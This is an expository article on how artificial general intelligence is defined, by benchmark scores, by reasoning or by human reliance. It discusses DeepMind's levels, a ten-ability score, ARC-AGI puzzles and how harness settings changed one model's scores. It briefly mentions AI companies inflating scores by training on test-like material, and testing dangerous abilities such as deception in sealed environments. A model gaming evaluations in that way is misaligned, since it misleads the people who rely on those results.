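# Defining artificial general intelligence by test scores, by reasoning, or by whether people still check its work

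## What AGI means and why its definition is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed label for AI with roughly the breadth of human mental ability. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could handle almost any mental work that a person can. People disagree about how to define it more precisely. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that its new model Astra meant AGI had arrived or was imminent. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that AI had reached AGI several years earlier by some older definitions, but still lacked essential faculties by others.

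Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that more evidence about AI systems won't settle the dispute over what AGI means, because the leading definitions measure different things. One grades performance across many tasks, another compares a system's profile of abilities with that of a well-educated adult, and another looks at how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that competent speakers never stop arguing over certain terms in politics, art and morality because those terms praise as well as describe. The paper leaves open whether "intelligence" meets all of Gallie's conditions. Its argument needs only the weaker prediction that evidence about capabilities will not end the dispute by itself.

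### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud was mainly worried about self-replicating factories, and he discussed AI as a second technology that could automate a war economy. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

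Gubrud's definition combines how the machine compares with a brain, how it thinks, and what people can use it for. Later writers have mostly defined AGI by one of these and argued with those who chose another.

Other people popularized the term. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but Goertzel disliked it because it implied that everyone else's work was "weak", which seemed the wrong word for Deep Blue, the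 IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The phrase also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Goertzel had doubts about "artificial general intelligence" too, since no real system is completely general and nobody has a very clear idea of what intelligence is.

He and his colleagues wanted a contrast with narrow AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that some researchers thought projects like Deep Blue had drawn the field into single tasks and away from its original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the word a pejorative that sorted researchers into those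 doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time, although many of the "narrow" projects later helped the whole field.

The goal has since changed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs, and according to Mitchell, common definitions then dropped physical tasks, so that AGI came to mean roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

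Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, points out that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that humans differ enormously in schooling, culture and access to tools, that there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding abilities up, and that humans are not fully general problem-solvers. On that argument, "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison, not a definition. This is a demanding standard, since many useful words lack a mathematical definition. But anyone who says "human-level" does have to choose the humans and the tasks, and that choice largely determines which systems qualify.

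### Three kinds of definition

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking in the way people do. People who care about level tend to define AGI by test scores, while people who care about likeness tend to define it by how a system reasons. AGI can also be defined by what a system's users do, such as whether they still check its work.

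A **benchmark definition** counts a system as AGI if it reaches a stated score or level on stated tests. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.) For example, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use an established psychological theory of human abilities to divide general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt psychologists' tests of people for machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on these tests and its GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the serious gaps. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is similar because it also judges performance, but it does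 so on paid work and without naming a test.

Under a **reasoning criterion**, a system is AGI only if it reasons, understands or learns in a general way, whatever its scores. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, and that it would have read far less than we have but would learn and reason much better. The AI researcher François Chollet likewise defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. He measures this with his own benchmark, so this approach overlaps with benchmark definitions, though a test can be evidence of general learning without defining it. Morris and colleagues want AGI defined by capabilities rather than processes, partly for practical reasons. For example, scientists have no agreed way to establish whether a machine is conscious,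 so nobody could apply a definition that required consciousness.

Under a **reliance-based definition**, AGI arrives when people routinely depend on AI output without first checking it for errors. A 2026 essay on "functional AGI" proposes this definition. It needs some condition of breadth, because people stopped checking pocket calculators long ago and nobody thinks a calculator is AGI. It also conflicts with Morris and colleagues' principle that a good definition should focus on potential, not deployment. They would call a system AGI once it had demonstrated the required tasks, even if law, ethics or public unease kept everyone from using it. A reliance-based definition would exclude that system because nobody depends on it.

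The same language model can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. A model that scores in the top tenth on a bar exam, as GPT-4 did on a simulated one, would meet a lenient benchmark definition that required only high marks on professional exams of this sort. Mitchell argues that such exams fail to distinguish a machine that regurgitates its training data from one with flexible ability, so the model might still fail a reasoning definition. It would also fail a reliance-based definition if the law firm that bought it had an associate read every line before anything went to court.

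### Two senses of "behavioural"

Benchmark definitions and reliance-based definitions are both "behavioural", but the former are based on the behaviour of the machine and the latter on the behaviour of the people who use it.

The classic test of a machine's behaviour is the imitation game, which Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?" Answering that question from the ordinary use of the words would mean taking something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to bring about the wrong answer and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.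 In the version most people know today, the judge has to tell a human from a machine.

Turing forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions (guessing would give 50). He admitted that the game was hard on machines, since one might think in a way quite unlike ours and lose, but he said this need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. He therefore meant a win to be some evidence that a machine thinks, even though a loss is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

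Turing also faced the objection that words on paper are not thought. Professor Jefferson had said in a lecture that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either, and that we follow a polite convention that everyone does. The judge turned out to be a weaker point in the test, which, as Morris and colleagues observe, often shows how easy people are to fool. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA, a simple text-processing program that imitated a psychotherapist, reportedly convinced many of its users that it understood them.

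In the imitation game, then, the human is the measuring instrument and the machine's answers are what he measures. In a reliance-based definition the humans' conduct is itself the thing measured. Neither involves opening the machine, so to anyone who holds a reasoning criterion they can look like the same mistake, but they come apart easily. A model that nobody has altered in any way could become AGI on a reliance-based definition because its users got busier, or stop being AGI because one of them lost a lawsuit. Its typed answers would be what they always were. (The separation isn't perfect. A gullible interrogator also changes the result of Turing's game, which is presumably why he specified an average one.)

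Turing's dismissal of the Gallup poll does not necessarily apply to reliance-based definitions, because a poll records what people say, while reliance is something they do, often when a mistake would harm them. He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but he offered this as a forecast about the use of words and kept it separate from his test.

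### The AI effect

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025, but the news drew little attention, as Deni Ellis Béchard notes in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025). Similarly, chess served as a stand-in for thinking until Deep Blue won, and then it mattered much less. People in the field have long joked that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

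In 1950, Turing listed things that people had told him no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He added that explaining how a machine could do one of them seldom impressed anyone, because people then thought the method "really rather base".

One explanation, argued by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is that people are protecting their sense that humans are special. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) reports experimental evidence of something similar. In the main experiment, as described by Stanford GSB, around 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality.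 However, they were rating what is essential to being human, which is a different question from what counts as intelligent.

The other explanation is that people sometimes change their criteria for general intelligence because they have learned something. Experts took skill at chess as a sign of general ability because in humans it seemed to accompany other kinds of cleverness. Deep Blue played superbly but could do nothing else, so people could reasonably conclude that chess was a poor sign, without any wish to protect human dignity.

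The two are hard to tell apart from outside, so people look for a criterion that will not move. One option is to set a pass mark in advance, although a sceptic can still accept the score and reject the test. A reasoning criterion is probably the most exposed to the AI effect, since a sceptic can say "it doesn't *really* understand" after any success. Reliance has some appeal because redefining intelligence doesn't change whether people check a system's work. Someone may insist that a system is only doing statistics and still send out its work unread. Sceptics are also no longer the only people trying to move the boundary. Musser observes that the field used to redraw it after every advance to keep machines and humans apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to collapse it.

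Part of that collapse comes from confusing two separate scales, breadth and level. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came when machines started to have language. He and Peter Norvig had said in 2023 that AGI was already here, because the models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but they also require performance, so a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably right is not yet good enough for them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the premise of both views, telling Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial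 or natural".

### What hangs on the definition

The definition of AGI matters partly because money depends on it. Musser writes that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment, and at least one large contract has depended on it. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI, and an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Scientific American asked at the time how such a panel would decide.

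Much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive reflects different definitions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Aguilera Briones cites survey figures that show how much wording can change the date. Experts' median year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but they did not give even odds of the similar-sounding "full automation of labour" until 2116. Anyone who quotes either date as the year experts expect AGI is therefore assuming a particular definition.

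Governments have begun to use the term AGI in strategies and policies. Mitchell warns that different interpretations of the term could change how those policies apply, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible". A legislator who uses the term therefore has to choose one definition, and that choice determines which systems the law will cover.

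## Defining AGI by test scores

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". As *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out, neither man named a definition, test or threshold, so it is hard to see what evidence could prove them wrong.

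A benchmark definition avoids this problem. Anyone who adopts one has to name the tests and the pass mark, ideally before the system exists, and other people can then run the tests. For example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Even people who dislike the tasks can check whether a given system has done eight of them. Applying a reliance-based definition, by contrast, would require finding out what millions of people do with AI output when nobody is watching.

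A score also applies only to the system that was tested. People who talk about what "AI" can do without saying which model they mean can easily credit one model with the abilities of several. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and verify it. AGI Society therefore treats the proof as evidence of what OpenAI is developing, not of what Astra can do.

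Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AI companies sometimes "juice" their scores by training on material very similar to the tests. The usual defence against this is to publish the rules and results but keep the questions secret, so the tests are only partly public and outsiders have to trust whoever holds the questions.

Researchers have proposed dozens of tests for AGI, but none is generally accepted. One test is whether a robot can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and another is whether a machine can hold down ordinary jobs. Three of the best-known approaches are a scale of levels, a score out of 100, and a series of puzzles that test how quickly a system learns.

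### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023, Morris and colleagues went through nine earlier definitions, from Turing's to OpenAI's, and drew out six principles for a good one. It should concern:

- what a system can do, not how it does it
- both breadth and quality of performance
- mental tasks, with physical ones as an optional extra
- potential, not deployment
- tasks that people value in real life
- stages along a path, not a single finishing line

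Their own proposal is a grid. One side separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other has six levels of performance.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
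| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were already Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues called them Emerging AGI. They thought that Competent AGI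 fitted most existing definitions of AGI, but that OpenAI's definition, which is based on valuable work, was closer to Exceptional. People who agree on every rating in the grid could therefore still disagree by two levels about when a system becomes AGI.

The fourth principle, "potential, not deployment", conflicts with reliance-based definitions. Morris and colleagues give the example of defining AGI by how much human labour it has replaced. No system could meet that definition until employers had adopted it, so a licensing board that kept AI out of medicine could delay AGI without affecting what any system can do. Defining AGI by whether a system *could* replace the labour avoids this problem.

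Safety is another reason. Some of the abilities Morris and colleagues want to test, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, are dangerous, and their principle lets testers examine them in a sealed-off environment. If a system had to be deployed to count as AGI, nobody could recognize a dangerous AGI until it was in use.

"Levels of AGI" uses a separate scale of autonomy to describe how people use AI, from no AI at all to a fully independent agent. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. The scale lists over-reliance and over-trust among the risks, so the paper treats the reliance that some definitions use to mark the arrival of AGI as partly a hazard to be managed.

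However, potential is harder to separate from use than the principle suggests, because a system's abilities can only be tested under particular conditions. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it draws better than most people, but they say it may be only Competent in practice, since most users struggle to write the instructions that produce its best results. They conclude that tests should approximate deployed performance rather than idealized performance. A tester can do this without a product launch by recruiting ordinary users and watching them in a laboratory, but she still has to decide what counts as ordinary conditions, and that decision can change the rating by a whole level.

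The grid also came without a test. Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks the test should include or what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed that the share would be very high but below 100 per cent. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. A critic can show that a system is not AGI at some level just by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it is AGI takes much longer, because it has to keep passing new tasks until its remaining failures are too unusual to matter.

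### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues went further and specified the tasks. They took ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence and used a well-educated adult as the standard of comparison. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many kinds of mental tests and using statistics to find which results tend to rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

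Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, which are divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. Many of the questions are easy for people. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps inside, Mary carries it to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. In a question on long-term memory, the system has to give the plot of a film that the user showed it last weekend.

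| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

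The total more than doubled in two years, mostly through gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but neither model could store new long-term memories. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project site still listed only these two models, so the newest systems had no official score.

Scores under this definition are less repeatable than they look in a table. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for people to grade by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on a fixed set of questions, but two honest graders could disagree about whether a system near the pass mark of 100 has reached it.

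The weights also matter. Avoiding hallucinations, or confident false statements, is worth 4 points out of 100, and both models scored 0. A model could therefore score 96 and still make things up. Equal weights make sense for measuring breadth, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. But someone deciding whether to send out a model's work unread would care more about those 4 points than about most of the others.

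### What the average hides

A system that scores 50 per cent on all ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 100 per cent on five and 0 per cent on the other five. The first is mediocre at everything, while the second might be excellent at mathematics but unable to see, hear or remember anything.

The geometric mean separates them. To calculate it, you multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. The first system still gets 50 per cent, but the second gets 0, because a single zero makes the product zero.

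Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They also say that a mind, like an engine, is held back by its weakest parts. If so, adding up the scores is an odd way to measure it, because high scores can hide a very low one.

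Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the average. He objects to what he calls compensability, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and he uses a family of means in which an exponent *p* controls how much of this is allowed:

*M(p)* = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on the *n* abilities. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the system's lowest score. Fourati calculates the result for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages them. GPT-4 drops from 27 per cent to 7, and GPT-5 drops from 58 (he starts one point above the published total) to 24.

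His method shows how much GPT-5's apparent progress depends on ignoring its worst ability, but the exact figures don't mean much. He reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, but it should be 0, because GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. He gets 16 per cent by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth. With a floor of 1 per cent, GPT-5 would get about 39 per cent, and the 24 per cent figure would rise too.

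Fourati also notes that his 24 per cent is close to the 18 per cent that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle test. This is weak support, since models can score low on a hard test for many reasons, and he uses a different test for the comparison with GPT-4.

A more basic objection to the geometric mean is that one zero makes the whole score zero, which would exclude some people even though humans are supposed to be the standard for general intelligence. A person deaf from birth might score close to zero on auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The ordinary average, however, penalizes a missing ability too little.

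Another option is to drop the total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework that Legg and Morris co-wrote, has its own list of ten "faculties", including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and each system's profile would show what percentage of the people it beats on each faculty.

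Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median on any of the ten faculties to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions. They propose a way to measure progress towards AGI but don't set a score that would count as reaching it.

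The comparison group has also changed, from adults with the relevant skill in 2023 to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This makes a big difference for specialized skills. Most adults in many countries can't translate from French, so a system with only a phrasebook could beat the median adult there, but it would have to translate well to beat the median translator.

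So far the framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the good tests are fully public, so models may have seen the answers. To fill the gaps, Burnell and Kelly launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions (*Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026). Profiles do not replace testing a system on the actual work before deploying it, which Burnell and colleagues call "absolutely critical".

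### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet objects to adding up skills because a skill may only show how much practice a system has had. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it in three hands and the other in three thousand. A test of skill would rate them the same. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so by his definition the first person is more intelligent, at least at this game. In The Decoder's *1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, he describes intelligence as working out what to do "when you don't have a solution already memorized". He thought models like GPT-4o mostly applied patterns memorized from human data, which works well until something new comes up.

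*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for his latest test, uses this to define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Chollet published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but made the rules more complicated. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. In one, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. According to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, the games rely only on basic ideas such as cause and effect, and leave out language and trivia,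 so training on large amounts of text shouldn't help much.

All three versions are meant to be solvable by ordinary people. When the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, launched ARC-AGI-2, each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts (ARC Prize, 2025). Language models on their own scored 0 per cent, and systems that reason at length before answering scored in single digits.

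A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20 per cent for five years, until OpenAI's o3 model exceeded that level and prompted the harder second version in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and that the best scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, although entrants had limited computing resources. ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent. In September, Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around it.

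### One model, two scores

That software is called a harness. It passes the model each new state of the game, sends back the model's moves, and controls what the model can remember in between.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames ARC Prize's official harness for the poor results of its earlier models. After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to make sense of the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared as well. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized long histories instead of losing them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that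 the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same games. (People can finish every game, but the score also penalizes wasted moves.)

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on unpublished games. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal set-up and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses. Its Provider Adapter lets the model keep its hidden reasoning and compress long histories, as OpenAI had wanted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

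| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. With effort held equal, the gap between harnesses is 36 points at max and 45 at high. Memory made far more difference than extra reasoning. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did at any effort setting without the adapter. The adapter runs cost roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness. The table shows that a test can be saturated under one harness and not under another. With the adapter, scores at every setting fall between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, so the test barely separates them, while scores on the Standard harness range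 from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent, scored with the adapter, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, scored on the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still an enormous improvement.

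ARC Prize and OpenAI differ on which score should count. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI prefers settings that match how people use its products. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize ran the tests, and OpenAI made its argument in July, before Astra came out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some critics attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization. For this test, ARC Prize's description of the adapter suggests that memory was the cause instead.

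The Standard harness seems better for comparing one company's model with another's, and the adapter for comparing a model with a person. A human player remembers why she made her last move, and it would be unfair to test her intelligence by wiping her memory after every turn. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is awkward, because it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when you hand them a calculator.

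Hendrycks and colleagues would probably be less impressed by the adapter. They call workarounds that hide a weakness "capability contortions", such as giving a model a huge working memory because it can't form long-term memories. A summary that lasts until the end of a game is enough for ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't show that the model will remember the game next week. A system could therefore score 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and still get 0 for memory storage on the ten-ability test.

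### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

The result looks even stronger on efficiency, Chollet's own measure. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed for each level. It expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because an AI might solve a game but need much more trial and error. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

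Astra learned these games more efficiently than people did, but ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI. It had said from the start that saturating the test wouldn't be proof. Under the definition, AGI must be able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as people do. ARC-AGI-3 covers only one kind of game, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result and every level has a fixed goal. Most of life isn't like that, and a new manager, for example, has no guarantee that she can complete the tasks she is given.

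Efficiency can also mean several things. Counting actions from the start of the game leaves out everything Astra learned in training. People still cost far less than Astra. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain for that long would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra's cheapest run through the test cost over $17,000.

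These are good reasons not to treat passing ARC-AGI-3 as achieving AGI, but they leave it unclear what would count. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the purpose of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap a moving target by definition. ARC Prize announced in advance that it would look for a new gap whenever systems closed one, so it isn't changing the rules because it dislikes the result. Still, although a system can fail any of these tests, passing one can't establish that it is AGI.

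ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better AI systems. This next step may be a bigger change, because the appeal of the series until now has been that ordinary people can do the tasks and machines can't. Very few people have made a major innovation, and hardly anyone can build a better AI system. A machine that failed such a test might still be able to learn anything an ordinary person can.

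A benchmark definition can only be met if somebody decides when to stop adding tests. Morris and colleagues suggest stopping when the only failures left are too specialized or unusual to matter in practice. That is sensible, but deciding which failures matter takes judgement, and defining AGI by test scores was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

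## Defining AGI by how a system reasons

A reasoning criterion avoids the question of when to stop adding tests, because on this view no number of passed tests would make a system AGI. Its supporters treat general intelligence as a property of the system and test scores as evidence of it, much as a high temperature is evidence of an infection. Popularity is weaker evidence, since people use a system for many reasons. Supporters still have to interpret the evidence, and they have reached opposite conclusions about the same models.

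### The argument that AGI is already here

The best-known case for saying yes appeared in the journal Nature in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then make an inference to the best explanation, which is how a doctor gets from a rash to measles. The argument has roughly five steps:

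1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. We know this about other people from what they say and do. Nobody looks inside a stranger's head to check that he understands.
3. It would be a double standard to demand more of a machine.
4. Language models now show the same kind of behaviour, across many subjects and often at a high level.
5. General intelligence explains this behaviour better than the alternatives do, such as the idea that models only recombine text from their training.

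The argument first assumes that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues mention the view that even humans lack it, but set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have made the same assumption. Turing had a precise concept of a universal computer, but it isn't clear to Easwaran that Turing would have applied it to intelligence.

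For the fourth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test study at UC San Diego, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans correctly. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because very few humans reach it.

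Chen and colleagues also treat general intelligence as a matter of degree. Any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but people can recognize clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. This conflicts with the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, who set the pass mark at 100 and gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories. Chen and colleagues could reply with a comparison made by David Duffy, another Daily Nous commenter. He likens language models to patients with neurological deficits, such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which leaves people struggling to form new memories, and he doesn't think such a deficit stops anyone from being generally intelligent. The comparison is fair up to a point, because both the patient and the model learned most of what they know before their memory problems began.

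Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that AGI was already here because language models accept any task that someone can put into words. Earlier AI systems did only the task their builders had chosen. The two compared the models of the time to ENIAC, which historians remember as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was already general, and its successors mostly improved on its speed and reliability.

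The analogy is weak in one respect, because a general-purpose computer will carry out a correct program, however slowly, whereas a language model may get a clear instruction wrong. Morris and colleagues would therefore still ask how well the model performs.

### How its defenders answer objections

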